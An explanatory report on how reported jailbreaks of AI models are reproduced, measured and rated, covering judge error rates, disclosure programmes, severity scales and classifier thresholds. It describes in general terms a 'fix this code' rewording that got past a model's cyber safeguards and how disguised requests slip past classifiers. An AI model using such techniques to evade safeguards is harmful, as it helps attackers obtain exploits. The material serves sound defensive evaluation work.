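Software engineers faced the problem of clean test results long before language models existed. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, asked how much confidence a period without failures can justify. Suppose a program fails at a constant but unknown rate, and that before the test we consider every possible rate equally likely. After t hours without a failure, the chance of another T hours without one is

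t / (t + T)

After 1,000 hours without a jailbreak, the chance of another 1,000 without one is 50%, and the chance of another 10,000 is only 9%. A clean record therefore supports predictions about a much shorter period, but rather weak ones about anything longer.

Some systems need far more than that. The usual target for the most critical functions of a passenger aircraft is less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours of flight. Showing this by testing alone would take on the order of a billion hours, or more than 100,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini concluded that nobody could show that complex software meets such a target, even by combining tests with evidence about how carefully the engineers had designed it.

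The same calculation works for jailbreak variants. If we start by treating every possible rate of universal jailbreaks as equally likely, then after 1,000 random variants with no success, there is about a 50% chance that the next 1,000 will include at least one. Someone who already has good reasons to trust Fable 5's safeguards could defend a more optimistic figure, but most of the support for it would come from those reasons rather than the test.

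Even this modest conclusion may be too strong for jailbreaks. Engineers can test flight software on inputs that resemble real flights, but attackers deliberately search for the rare input that makes a model fail. The failure rate can also jump when someone publishes a working prompt.

In other ways, the comparison is too strict. A software fault in flight can kill everyone on board before anyone can repair it. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can often block a jailbreak prompt soon after discovering it, and many jailbreaks do little harm in the meantime. Developers don't need aircraft-level reliability against a prompt that produces a rude poem, but they need much stronger evidence than a few thousand failed attacks when a single answer could cause serious harm before they notice it.

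## How is a reported jailbreak reproduced and confirmed?

A jailbreak report usually starts with one conversation in which a model did something its safeguards should have prevented. Before anyone can rate or fix the jailbreak, a tester has to show that the prompt caused this behavior and that the answer would help an attacker.

### Recording the original run

The tester first saves everything that could have affected the answer. This includes the whole conversation, with any files and background instructions, because an earlier message may have caused the jailbreak even if the last one appears to be the cause. The tester also records the exact model version, the date, and settings such as how long the model reasons and how random its answers are.

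The record should show which safeguards were active and whether any were triggered. When Fable 5's classifiers block a request, Anthropic notifies the user and sends the request to the less capable Opus 4.8. A tester who saved only the answer could report a jailbreak of Fable 5 even though Opus 4.8 wrote the answer.

Whether a jailbreak can be reproduced also depends on the product the model is used in. Timm and colleagues sent all their prompts directly to the developers' services and gave the models no tools, so their results don't show how the same prompts would work in a coding assistant that can open files and run programs.

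### Repeating the run

The tester then resends the same prompt many times, because a model can refuse it once and answer it the next time. Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, measured this variation on 20 open models. They applied 33 jailbreak techniques to 313 harmful requests and collected ten answers from each model to each of the 10,329 resulting prompts. An automated judge scored the answers from 0 (safe or irrelevant) to 1 (fully helpful and harmful).

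Most prompts got the same score on all ten runs, but for nearly one in five, the scores ranged from the lowest possible to the highest. A tester who ran one of these prompts once might have seen a complete failure or a complete success.

Some of the variation may have come from the judge, which was a language model. The answers were also generated with moderate randomness. Setting the randomness to zero doesn't always help. Angell and colleagues cite earlier work in which two versions of GPT-4 still answered the same prompt differently at that setting.

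A success rate from a few runs is only a rough estimate, so it needs an interval. For small samples, a common choice is the Wilson interval, which Timm and colleagues also use. If a share p of n runs succeeded, the 95% interval is

(p + z²/2n ± z · √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96

For three successes in ten runs, p is 0.3 and n is 10. The formula gives (0.492 ± 0.343) / 1.384, or about 11% to 60%. The jailbreak might work one time in nine or more often than not. More runs narrow the range:

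| Successes | Observed rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 100% | 21% to 100% |
| 0 of 10 | 0% | 0% to 28% |
| 3 of 10 | 30% | 11% to 60% |
| 30 of 100 | 30% | 22% to 40% |
| 300 of 1,000 | 30% | 27% to 33% |

A developer who tries a reported prompt ten times without success has not refuted the report, since the prompt could still work more than a quarter of the time.

The tester shouldn't count the run that prompted the report towards the jailbreak's success rate. People report the attempts that worked, and the reporter may have made 50 others that didn't. The tester should also ask the reporter how many attempts came before the success.

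Angell and colleagues summarise each prompt's ten scores by their average and their highest. The average shows how reliably the jailbreak works, and the highest shows how bad its worst answer was. An attacker who can keep retrying cares more about the highest score. But that score can only rise with more runs, so it means little unless the tester also gives the number of runs.

### Changing the wording and the target

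Even 1,000 runs of one prompt show only how the model responds to that prompt. To find out how narrow the jailbreak is in its input, the tester changes the wording and keeps the target the same. Changing the target while keeping the wording shows how narrow it is in its output.

For "fix this code", the first test would use other ordinary phrases, such as a request to tidy the program or make it pass its tests. The second would use the original phrase on other programs, with different kinds of flaws and a range of difficulty. The tester should include some programs that have no known flaw. If the model reports serious problems in those too, some of its apparent discoveries elsewhere may be lucky guesses.

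Runs of a jailbreak that share the same wording are not independent. Suppose a tester runs ten wordings ten times each, and five wordings always work while the others never do. The overall success rate is 50%, but a confidence interval that treats this as 50 successes in 100 independent runs would be far too narrow for predicting the rate on new wordings, because the tester has sampled only ten wordings. Testers can avoid this problem by reporting the result for each wording separately.

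### Running the request without the jailbreak

The tester also sends the plain request, without the jailbreak, to see whether the model would have answered anyway. In FAR.AI's control runs, GPT-5.6 Sol answered the plain request at least once.

Confirming a jailbreak requires running the plain request as many times as the jailbreak. The public accounts of the Amazon tests don't say how many times the researchers asked Fable 5 to review the code or how many times they asked it to fix the code. If both wordings had a 50% chance of getting an answer, running each once would produce a refusal followed by an answer a quarter of the time, even though the rewording made no difference.

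Running the plain request and the jailbreak ten times each may still not show whether the jailbreak's wording makes a difference. Suppose the plain request fails all ten times and the jailbreak succeeds three times. If the wording made no difference, all three successes would still come from the jailbreak runs about 11% of the time. With six successes, that chance drops to about 0.5%.

### Running it on other models

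Running the same task on other models, as Anthropic did after the Amazon report, shows how much an attacker gains from the jailbreak that they couldn't get elsewhere. The comparison is fair only if every model gets the same prompts, tools and number of attempts.

Testers can also try the jailbreak on other models to learn which other developers need to know about it. Angell and colleagues found that a jailbreak was more likely to carry over if it was strong on the first model and if the two models represented ordinary text in similar ways. They measured similarity by comparing which harmless prompts had similar internal representations in each model. No pair of very similar models had weak transfer. The study covered only open models without separate classifiers, so another company's filters might still block a jailbreak that carries over to its model.

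### Checking that the output works

An answer can look dangerous but be useless, so a specialist has to check it. This is fairly easy for a supposed software exploit. The specialist can run it on an isolated copy of the flawed program, where it should work, and then on a repaired copy, where it should fail. Nobody can safely test instructions for a biological weapon this way, so experts mostly have to judge them by reading.

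Timm and colleagues did not check whether answers to technical requests were correct. Five of FAR.AI's red-teamers, who were not specialists in the subjects, labelled 600 answers to check the automated judge. They counted an answer to a technical request as a jailbreak if it was specific and consistent enough for a specialist to assess. FAR.AI's counts therefore measure how often models gave detailed, relevant answers to dangerous requests, and some of those answers may have been wrong.

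The specialist should also note how many outputs were useless and how much work people did by hand. If a jailbreak produces 20 supposed flaws and only one is real, an attacker needs the skill to identify the real one. For this reason, such a jailbreak gets a lower score for capability gain on Anthropic's draft rating scale.

### When the judge is wrong

Specialists can't read every answer in a large test, so automated judges usually decide first. FAR.AI's judge scores each answer on three things: how far it complies, how relevant it is, and how much of the expected harmful content it contains. It counts the answer as a jailbreak only if all three scores are high enough, which probably explains why it rarely raises false alarms but often misses real jailbreaks.

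Compared with the human labels, it wrongly flagged 2.3% of non-jailbreak answers and missed 23.6% of jailbreaks. The error rates differed by subject. It wrongly flagged 7.6% of harmless answers about chemical threats, and it missed 33% of jailbreaks in biology and 11.4% in cybersecurity.

A false-alarm rate of 2.3% sounds low, but it can swamp the real findings when jailbreaks are rare. Suppose a tester collects 10,000 answers and 10 of them are true jailbreaks:

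| | True jailbreaks | Other answers |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 10 | 9,990 |
| Flagged by the judge | about 8 | about 230 |
| Not flagged | about 2 | about 9,760 |

The judge flags about 238 responses, and only about 3% of those are real jailbreaks. A tester who treated the share of flagged responses as the attack success rate would report 2.4% when the true rate was 0.1%.

True jailbreaks were common in FAR.AI's own sample, by contrast. The published rates imply that about 245 of the 600 answers were jailbreaks and that about 96% of the answers the judge flagged were jailbreaks. Both calculations use the same error rates for the judge and differ only in the share of true jailbreaks.

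The 3% is illustrative because FAR.AI's error rates may not hold in a full test. The researchers chose 400 of the 600 answers so that the judge had flagged about half of them. In ordinary use, the judge flags far fewer answers, so its false-alarm rate is probably lower than 2.3% and its miss rate higher. But even if the false-alarm rate were ten times lower, only about a quarter of the alarms in the example would be real.

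A second judge helps if it makes different mistakes. With the same error rates and fully independent errors, two judges would both flag about six of the ten true jailbreaks and only about five harmless answers. Real judges probably make some of the same mistakes, so the gain would be smaller. The red-team study of Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 reduced this problem with its panel of five judges. A person could also read all 238 flagged answers, which is much less work than reading 10,000, though this wouldn't recover the two jailbreaks the judge missed.

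The choice of judge also matters. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six automated judges from recent research on two sets of human-labelled answers. The best was JADES, which splits a harmful request into smaller questions and scores the answer on each. It agreed with the human labels on 92.3% of the first set and 95.2% of the second, and it wrongly counted 5.8% and 3.9% of the failed attempts as successful.

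JailbreakBench's judge, which gives a single overall verdict, agreed with people on 85.5% of the second set. Only 73 of the 330 answers were successful jailbreaks, so even a judge that called every answer a failed jailbreak would have agreed with people on 78%. More than a third of the answers that JailbreakBench's judge flagged as jailbreaks were false alarms.

Mu's ranking is tentative. Both sets are small and in English, and each came from researchers who had also built one of the six judges. JADES also did best on the other team's set, so favouritism is a less likely explanation for its lead. Mu ran five of the judges on a shared language model, so they may perform differently as originally released. Still, the judges' results differ enough that success rates from studies with different judges are not directly comparable.

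Judge error matters less when a tester repeats one reported prompt. If none of ten answers were harmful, a judge with a 2.3% false-alarm rate would flag at least one about 21% of the time, but three or more only about 0.1% of the time. Ten answers are also few enough for a specialist to read.

### Why outsiders can rarely repeat a finding

Anyone can download the 20 models that Angell and colleagues used and run the same prompts. Outsiders can't download Fable 5, which runs on servers that Anthropic controls. Anthropic retrained a classifier to block the Amazon technique before the model returned, and says the classifiers may change again. If an outsider tried the technique now and failed, the reason could be the retrained classifier or a mistake in the original finding.

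Keeping an old configuration available to approved testers would solve this. Anthropic already gives approved testers in its biology bounty free access to a special version of its latest model, but that version matches the current safeguards, not older ones.

Researchers also withhold prompts for good reason. FAR.AI removed operational details from its public report and offers the full version on request to governments, AI safety institutes, leading developers and established security researchers. The public therefore has to rely on these readers to check the work.

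Other findings depend on the tester's skill. The Amazon researchers turned Fable 5's output into test scripts by hand, and someone with less experience might have been unable to do so. A good report therefore lists every manual step, so that a second person can follow them and check whether the result depends on the original tester.

Outsiders also take a legal risk. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) point out in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* that trying to get harmful answers breaks developers' usage policies, and that legal protections for security research may not clearly cover jailbreaks.

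### Where researchers can report a jailbreak

According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, OpenAI and Anthropic are the only leading developers with definite routes for reporting jailbreaks. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI exclude jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting security flaws, where they have such programmes. Barton-Cooper says he emailed SpaceXAI about a universal jailbreak in October 2025, with evidence that it had produced instructions for a chemical weapon, and got only an automated reply.

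Under Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026), researchers can earn up to $35,000 for a new universal jailbreak that gets detailed answers to a set of harmful biology questions. They have to apply and sign a non-disclosure agreement, which forbids them to discuss any jailbreak without Anthropic's consent, even after it has been fixed. Narrow jailbreaks don't qualify for payment.

The other programme covers cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5. Anthropic opened it on HackerOne, a website that handles flaw reports for companies, around the time the model returned. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say that anyone can take part without a non-disclosure agreement, report the same jailbreak to other companies, and publish the finding after agreeing on the timing with Anthropic. The programme doesn't pay participants. Anthropic also said it was creating a team to watch its main reporting channels around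 the clock.

Governments have mostly heard about jailbreaks from developers or personal contacts, as they did with the Amazon finding. On 30 June Anthropic promised to notify the government quickly of significant jailbreaks and to share its new safeguards for independent testing. It did not define "significant", so it will decide which ones to report.

### Proposals for better reporting

A jailbreak that works on several companies' models takes more work to report. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, for example, researchers should report a flaw that affects several AI services to each organisation separately. *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (Longpre and Appel, 2025) presents a call by 34 authors for legal and practical protections for outside researchers and a shared system for passing on their reports.

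Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre released FLARE-AI, a version of such a system, on 1 July (*AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*, 2026). A researcher fills in one report, and the system is meant to send it to everyone who needs it. At launch it was a demonstration that delivered reports to only a few organisations. It connects to CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that has coordinated the repair of software flaws since 1988. Experts there review each report and, if it warrants action, arrange disclosure with the affected companies (Carnegie Mellon University, *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*).

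Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent organisation to go further, by grading jailbreaks, setting a deadline for the fix and publishing how long each developer took. Developers now grade reports themselves and have a reason to play down serious ones. They may even have a reason not to reply, since a record that they knew about a danger could help someone sue them later. The conflict of interest Gleave describes is real, though he runs FAR.AI, which tests models for developers and governments and could benefit from more outside testing.

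Google doubts that disclosure programmes suit jailbreaks, arguing that fixing a jailbreak takes long-term work across several disciplines. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples. Even if Google is right that fixes take long-term work, it would still need the reports to know what to work on.

### Should researchers publish the details?

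Publishing a jailbreak lets others check it, puts pressure on a slow developer and warns companies with similar models. It also lets attackers copy it, possibly before every affected company has fixed it. Publishing a flaw in ordinary software also alerts users that they need to install a fix. For AI models, this benefit applies mainly to downloaded models, because users of a hosted model don't have to install anything.

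Barton-Cooper and Gleave would let developers keep full prompts and harmful answers secret, but allow researchers to describe their work in general terms after a fix or a set waiting period. Researchers could also tell governments and other affected companies. Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that rules imposing permanent silence can backfire because some researchers will refuse to join and will instead post their findings on social media.

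This compromise works well for a jailbreak that depends on a long, peculiar text, since a general description doesn't reveal the text. It works less well for "fix this code", because an attacker can learn almost everything from a one-sentence description, so a waiting period matters more there.

Much of the information needed to check a finding is safe to publish, because an attacker gains little from learning the model version, the number of runs, the success rate and its confidence interval, or how often the request worked without rewording. Amazon or Anthropic could release these details for the June finding without the code or the exploit, and outsiders could then judge how reliably the rewording worked.

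## How is the severity of a jailbreak rated?

Once testers have confirmed a jailbreak, the developer has to decide how urgent it is. Security teams make the same decision about software flaws, often using the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which gives each flaw a score from 0 to 10. Jailbreaks had no widely accepted equivalent in June 2026, when Anthropic and the US government disagreed about how serious the Amazon finding was.

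Two proposals have appeared since. Anthropic published a draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale in early July, and Quartz (2026) reports that Amazon, Microsoft and Google are among the partners working on it. The Frontier Model Forum released version 1.0 of its Jailbreak Rating Framework in November and is taking comments until 21 December. Both cover only jailbreaks that help with hacking. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* describes Anthropic's scale as explicitly modelled on CVSS and as a sign that AI developers now accept what people who manage software flaws learned years ago.

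### Anthropic's draft scale

Anthropic scores a jailbreak on four axes. The first, capability gain, measures how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing resources, such as vulnerability scanners and public hacking tools. A jailbreak gets the top score of 4 if its output matches a specialist's work or greatly speeds it up, and misuse would have severe consequences.

Breadth is the number of distinct targets, tasks or attack types on which the same technique works. A technique that works on only one vulnerability scores zero. *Anthropic Cyber Jailbreak Bug Bounty & Severity Framework (Para Fable o "Mythos")* (2026), from the Spanish security blog El lado del mal, explains breadth as whether a technique works for one prompt, one type of prompt, or everything the user asks afterwards.

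Ease of weaponisation is how little effort and skill an attacker needs to turn a known technique into a working attack. It concerns skill with language models, whereas capability gain concerns skill in hacking. A jailbreak that revealed a flaw professional hackers would have missed would be a large capability gain, but it would score low for ease of weaponisation if it took hours of careful prompting by someone who knows the model well.

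Discoverability is how easily an attacker could obtain the technique. A technique gets the highest score if it is public or so easy to find that it might as well be. It scores zero if finding it takes months of specialist work or if a trusted reporter keeps it confidential. *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) describes a middle level for techniques that standard red-teaming would find.

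Assessors add the four scores and convert the total into a level: CJS-0 (informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) or CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times as serious as the one below. According to Mitchell, Anthropic's examples include a publicly shared prompt that disables a model's safety behaviour across many hacking tasks (CJS-4) and a harmless database attack of the kind found in common tutorials (CJS-0).

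If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0. Otherwise, the total score sets a minimum level, which assessors can raise but not lower. They might raise it because one output is severe enough to need a response by itself, because the developer has no quick fix, or because the jailbreak becomes much more dangerous when combined with other known ones.

A jailbreak that is narrow in its output therefore scores lower on breadth, and one that is narrow in its input usually scores lower on discoverability.

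### The Frontier Model Forum's framework

The Forum's framework also has four axes, each scored from 0 to 3. Tom's Hardware describes the two ends of each:

| Axis | Score of 0 | Score of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | No improvement on existing models and tools | The jailbroken model is about as capable as one without safeguards |
| Capability scope | Works for one action or target and can't be adapted | Works for at least two unrelated kinds of hacking task without a redesign |
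| Ease of deployment | People with a lot of knowledge have to steer the model | A novice can use it to automate an attack with little effort |
| Ease of discovery | Takes heavy spending, privileged access or specialised infrastructure | Anyone can look it up and use it |

Capability gain and scope measure severity, while ease of deployment and ease of discovery measure likelihood. The framework adds the scores from the two categories to get a final rating from low to critical. Capability gain also sets a floor and a ceiling on the rating. Presumably, a jailbreak with no gain can't be rated high even if it's easy to use, and one with a very large gain can't be rated low even if it's hard to find.

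On the capability gain axis, a score of zero depends on what other tools can do, but a three depends on what the same model could do with no safeguards. These definitions don't conflict for a model that is far ahead of its rivals. But if a model is no better than its rivals, a jailbreak that removes every safeguard fits both. It should probably be scored zero, since the framework is meant to rate what a jailbreak adds to the tools attackers already have.

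The scope axis is strict at the low end, but its top score, 3, covers a wide range of jailbreaks. A jailbreak that unlocks both finding flaws and writing malware scores 3, the same as one that unlocks every kind of attack. A scope score of 3 therefore doesn't mean that a jailbreak would pass FAR.AI's 75% threshold for a universal jailbreak.

The Forum is still collecting comments on version 1.0 and advises against relying on it yet. It also says developers should handle a jailbreak that scores zero through ordinary measures, such as platform policies and standard cybersecurity ratings, rather than ignore it.

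### Two worked ratings

Neither Anthropic nor the Forum appears to have published a rating of the Amazon finding. Unofficial scores can still show how the rules work, especially when compared with scores for a hypothetical jailbreak that is much narrower and much more harmful.

Suppose a specialist spends four months and a large sum looking for a way past a model's safeguards. She finds a prompt that makes the model reveal a previously unknown flaw in the software most hospitals use to store patient records, along with a working exploit. The prompt fails on every other program, she has to guide the model at every step, and she tells only the developer.

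| Author's own scores | Amazon finding, Anthropic's draft | Amazon finding, Forum | Hospital flaw, Anthropic's draft | Hospital flaw, Forum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | 0 | 0 | 4 | 3 |
| Breadth or scope | Not scored | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Ease of weaponisation or deployment | Not scored | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Discoverability or ease of discovery | Not scored | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Total before any override | 0 | 6 | 4 | 3 |

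The Amazon finding's zeros for capability gain depend on Anthropic's claim that weaker models matched the results. If that is right, the finding is CJS-0 on Anthropic's scale and belongs at the bottom of the Forum's. Its other scores on the Forum's scale are higher because "fix this code" works on different programs and anyone can now copy it from the news, though its deployment score is still low because the researchers did several steps by hand.

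Simple addition gives the Amazon finding 6 on the Forum's scale and the hospital flaw 3, so a request that gave attackers nothing new would rank above one that could shut down hospitals. The Forum's floor and ceiling should correct this order, though how far the hospital flaw rises depends on how high the floor is.

On Anthropic's scale, the hospital flaw scores only on capability gain. The critical level, CJS-4, is for the highest combined scores, so the flaw's total would probably fall below it. But assessors could still raise the flaw to CJS-4, and they would have good reason to, because it closely matches Anthropic's example of an output that justifies a higher level.

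The Amazon rating is less certain than its zeros suggest, because it depends heavily on which programs the testers happened to try. No published test rules out that the same request could also reveal flaws that weaker models miss. If it did, a capability gain of 2 would lift the ceiling on the Forum's scale and bring the total to 8 out of 12, even though the jailbreak's wording would be exactly the same.

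A jailbreak's severity rating also depends on whether it stays secret. If the hospital prompt leaked, its score for ease of discovery would rise from 0 to 3 and its total on the Forum's scale would double from 3 to 6, even though neither the model nor the prompt had changed.

### How the baseline moves

Both scales measure capability gain against the tools available at the time, so a rating can fall as those tools improve. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a flaw in the Log4j software that many programs use to record their activity. IBM's *What is Log4Shell?* estimates that 10% of digital assets, including web applications and servers, were vulnerable when researchers discovered the flaw in November 2021. Attackers could use the flaw to steal data or install ransomware.

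Anthropic imagines someone jailbreaking a model to find Log4Shell in December 2021 and someone doing so today, with the model doing essentially the same thing both times. The 2021 jailbreak would have been serious, assuming that no other tool could find the flaw. Today every scanner detects Log4Shell, so the capability gain is zero and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0.

By contrast, a briefing from the US health department, HHS, lists Log4Shell's CVSS score as 10 out of 10, and better scanners don't reduce that score. CVSS describes what an attacker could do to a computer that still has the flaw, whereas the CJS level describes what the attacker gains from the jailbreak. An unrepaired server is still in danger, but attackers don't need a jailbreak to exploit it.

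A narrow jailbreak's severity rating can drop suddenly when the baseline changes. Once the maker of the hospital software publishes the flaw and scanners start detecting it, the invented jailbreak gives attackers nothing new, because it never worked on anything else. A broader jailbreak that kept finding new flaws would hold its rating until other tools could do the same.

The capability gain from a jailbreak can shrink quickly. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 as the first model that could build sophisticated exploits from start to finish on its own. By late September, *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reported that GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, had strong abilities of the same kind. A jailbreak that unlocked this skill could have provided a large capability gain in April and a much smaller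 one five months later. A rating is therefore hard to interpret without its date and a list of the tools the assessors compared against.

### Should weak safeguards elsewhere lower a rating?

GLM-5.3 is an open-weight model, so anyone can download it and run it on their own computers. In simulated tests, Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get past its safeguards 64% to 100% of the time. The same techniques all failed against the safeguarded Claude models they tested. They work at Anthropic, which benefits from the comparison. But CAISI, the government's testing centre, also found that GLM-5.3 was the most capable open-weight model for cyber tasks.

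On a relative scale, the release of such a model lowers the rating of any Fable 5 jailbreak that unlocks the same abilities. This can seem perverse, because the rating falls as a result of another company's carelessness, while Fable 5 is no safer and Anthropic may have done nothing about the jailbreak.

The case for a relative scale is that fixing a jailbreak helps only if it takes something away from attackers. Someone who can get an exploit from GLM-5.3 loses little when Fable 5 refuses to write it. Tom's Hardware gives the example of a jailbreak that helps attackers flood a website with traffic. They can already buy this service on the black market, so the jailbreak matters only if it produces a better attack than the ones on sale. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* similarly says that tests of dangerous abilities should measure how a model changes an attacker's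 path to harm, and notes that guidance from the US standards agency NIST takes a similar approach.

This reasoning can become circular when several developers use it. Suppose two companies have equally capable models and somebody jailbreaks both. The first company rates its jailbreak zero because attackers could use the second company's model, and the second company does the same because attackers could use the first's. Yet attackers have an ability they would lose if both companies fixed their models. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* makes the related point that an attacker can respond to one model's refusal by trying another.

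Assessors could avoid this circularity by comparing a jailbreak only with tools that would still be available if every developer fixed its known jailbreaks. GLM-5.3 would count, because nobody can recall downloaded copies. A rival's hosted model would count only for what it does without a jailbreak. Neither proposal appears to include such a rule. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) had already called the choice of baseline an open question that might need a common approach across the industry.

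### A formula that rewards reach

An older scoring system avoids the problem by having no baseline. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation Framework (JEF)* comes from a company that pays researchers for jailbreaks, and it gives each technique a score from 0 to 10:

JEF score = 10 × (0.25 × BV + 0.15 × BM + 0.3 × RT + 0.3 × FD)

BV is the share of tested vendors whose models the technique jailbreaks, and BM is the share of tested models it jailbreaks. RT, or retargetability, is the share of forbidden subjects it works on, and is zero if the technique can't be adapted to other subjects. FD, or fidelity, is the average quality of the output.

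Suppose a jailbreak gets perfect instructions for making a nerve agent from one model and does nothing else. 0DIN counts up to five vendors and 31 models, so BV is 1/5 and BM is 1/31. Counting quality only where the jailbreak works, FD is 1. The score is

10 × (0.25 × 0.2 + 0.15 × 0.032 + 0.3 × 0 + 0.3 × 1) ≈ 3.5

A jailbreak that works on every vendor, model and subject but gives answers of only 70% quality scores 9.1. Even if the nerve agent jailbreak worked on all 31 models, it would score only 7.0, because it would still get no points for retargetability.

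The formula also ignores how harmful the subject is. One of 0DIN's five standard tests checks whether a model will reproduce the opening chapter of the first Harry Potter book. A jailbreak that did only this, but did it perfectly on one model, would also score 3.5. The JEF score measures how widely a technique works and how good its output is, but it is a poor guide to the damage a narrow jailbreak could do.

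It is still useful to know how many vendors' models a jailbreak works on, because that shows how many companies need a warning. Neither of the two cyber scales measures this. *JEF Framework Expansion* (Thal, 2026) describes seven active scoring modules in 0DIN's system, which cover drugs, chemical and biological threats, genetic manipulation and copyright. None covers hacking, so the system has no standard test for a request like the one in the Amazon report.

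### What can addition hide?

Adding scores makes sense if each score works like a logarithm, because adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the underlying quantities. Multiplying would be reasonable for jailbreaks, since the expected harm is roughly the damage from one attack times the number of attacks. Both scales need a special rule for zero capability gain because multiplying by zero gain should give zero added risk, but adding a score of zero leaves the points from the other axes in place.

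The method works only if a step on any axis increases the risk by the same factor. The levels are verbal descriptions in order of seriousness, and nothing guarantees that the steps between them are equal. Suppose each step of capability gain multiplies the expected harm by 10, and each step on the other three axes multiplies it by 3. On the Forum's scale, two jailbreaks might then compare as follows:

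| | Scores on the four axes | Total | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare and severe | 3, 0, 0, 0 | 3 | 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000 |
| Modest on every axis | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 4 | 10 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 270 |

The first jailbreak causes almost four times as much expected harm but has the lower total. Different weights could correct the ranking in this example, but nobody has enough data on real attacks to choose them with confidence.

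*LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* (2025) points out that risk assessments typically analyse how often a harmful event happens separately from how bad its consequences are. The Forum's framework first separates the two, then combines them into one rating. Readers who see only that rating can't tell whether it reflects a frequent nuisance or an unlikely disaster. Publishing the four scores next to the rating would solve this with almost no extra work.

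Anthropic can raise a jailbreak's level and the Forum sets a floor, so a jailbreak that could cause a catastrophe need not be rated low because its total is low. Assessors can use these safeguards only if they know about the severe output or have tested for the ability that would produce it.

### Who chooses the scores?

Developers will probably rate many jailbreaks of their own models, and the rules leave much to their judgement. They decide which rival tools to use for comparison and whether the output would impress a specialist. Developers also have an interest in playing down serious findings, which matters most when they rate capability gain, because a zero there ends the scoring on Anthropic's scale.

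The industry is also writing the severity scales. The Frontier Model Forum's six members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Amazon, which reported the Fable 5 jailbreak and is a large investor in Anthropic, is helping to draft Anthropic's scale. All six companies have a stake in how serious the June finding is judged to be, though this doesn't mean that the scales are biased.

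Letting developers make the first assessment is practical because they can test the unrestricted model, read the logs and see whether anyone has already used the technique, which outsiders usually can't do. Anthropic's rule against lowering a level after adding up the scores removes one way to play down a finding. Because the axes are public, a critic can also say exactly which score looks wrong, which for the Amazon finding is the zero for capability gain.

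Several teams could check the scales by rating the same jailbreaks without seeing one another's scores. If the developer's ratings are consistently lower than the others, its judgement is probably affecting the result. Kumari reports that the Forum plans to test version 1.0 on different jailbreaks. Those tests would be more informative if some assessors came from outside the member companies.

### Jailbreaks that the scales don't cover

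Neither scale rates jailbreaks that help with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. Barton-Cooper and Gleave warn that limited jailbreaks in high-risk areas are still dangerous. A low score for breadth could be especially misleading there, because an attacker who wants to release one pathogen needs help only with that pathogen. Capability gain and discoverability could be applied to biology fairly easily, but ease of weaponisation would have to account for laboratory work, which may be much harder than getting the instructions.

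Some jailbreaks of business software also fit the scales poorly. Suppose a company connects an assistant to its customer database, and a jailbreak makes the assistant hand over the records. The attacker has learned nothing new about hacking, so the capability gain could be zero even though thousands of people have lost their privacy. Kumari reports that Microsoft advises judging such an incident by its consequences, including whether someone gained unauthorised access or set off automated actions. By that standard, the same jailbreak could be trivial in a chatbot with no access to private data but an emergency in an assistant connected to the customer database.

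## Can a narrow jailbreak be fixed without blocking legitimate work?

A developer can block a narrow jailbreak without blocking much legitimate work if the prompt looks unlike anything honest users send. The bakery could block the limerick about a lighthouse, and hardly any customer would notice. "Fix this code" is much harder to block because programmers make the same request all day.

### How a threshold trades missed attacks for false alarms

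A classifier typically gives each request a risk score, and the developer chooses the threshold above which requests are blocked. Some harmless requests score high and some harmful ones score low, so every threshold wrongly blocks some requests and wrongly allows others.

Suppose the scores of harmless requests follow a bell curve centred on 0 and those of harmful requests follow one centred on 3, both with a standard deviation of 1. With 100,000 harmless requests and 1,000 harmful ones, the mistakes would be:

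| Threshold | Harmful requests missed | Harmless requests blocked |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 309 | 621 |
| 2.0 | 159 | 2,275 |
| 1.5 | 67 | 6,681 |
| 1.0 | 23 | 15,866 |

As the threshold falls, lowering it further blocks more harmless requests for each extra harmful one caught. Going from 2.5 to 2.0 blocks 11 more harmless requests for each extra harmful one, but going from 1.5 to 1.0 blocks about 209.

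A safety margin amounts to a deliberately low threshold for blocking requests. Anthropic made the margin for Fable 5 much larger than in any earlier launch, partly because a margin helps catch harmful requests that are mildly disguised. If a jailbreak lowers every harmful request's score by one point, the share that gets through rises from 7% to 31% at a threshold of 1.5, but only from 2% to 16% at 1.0.

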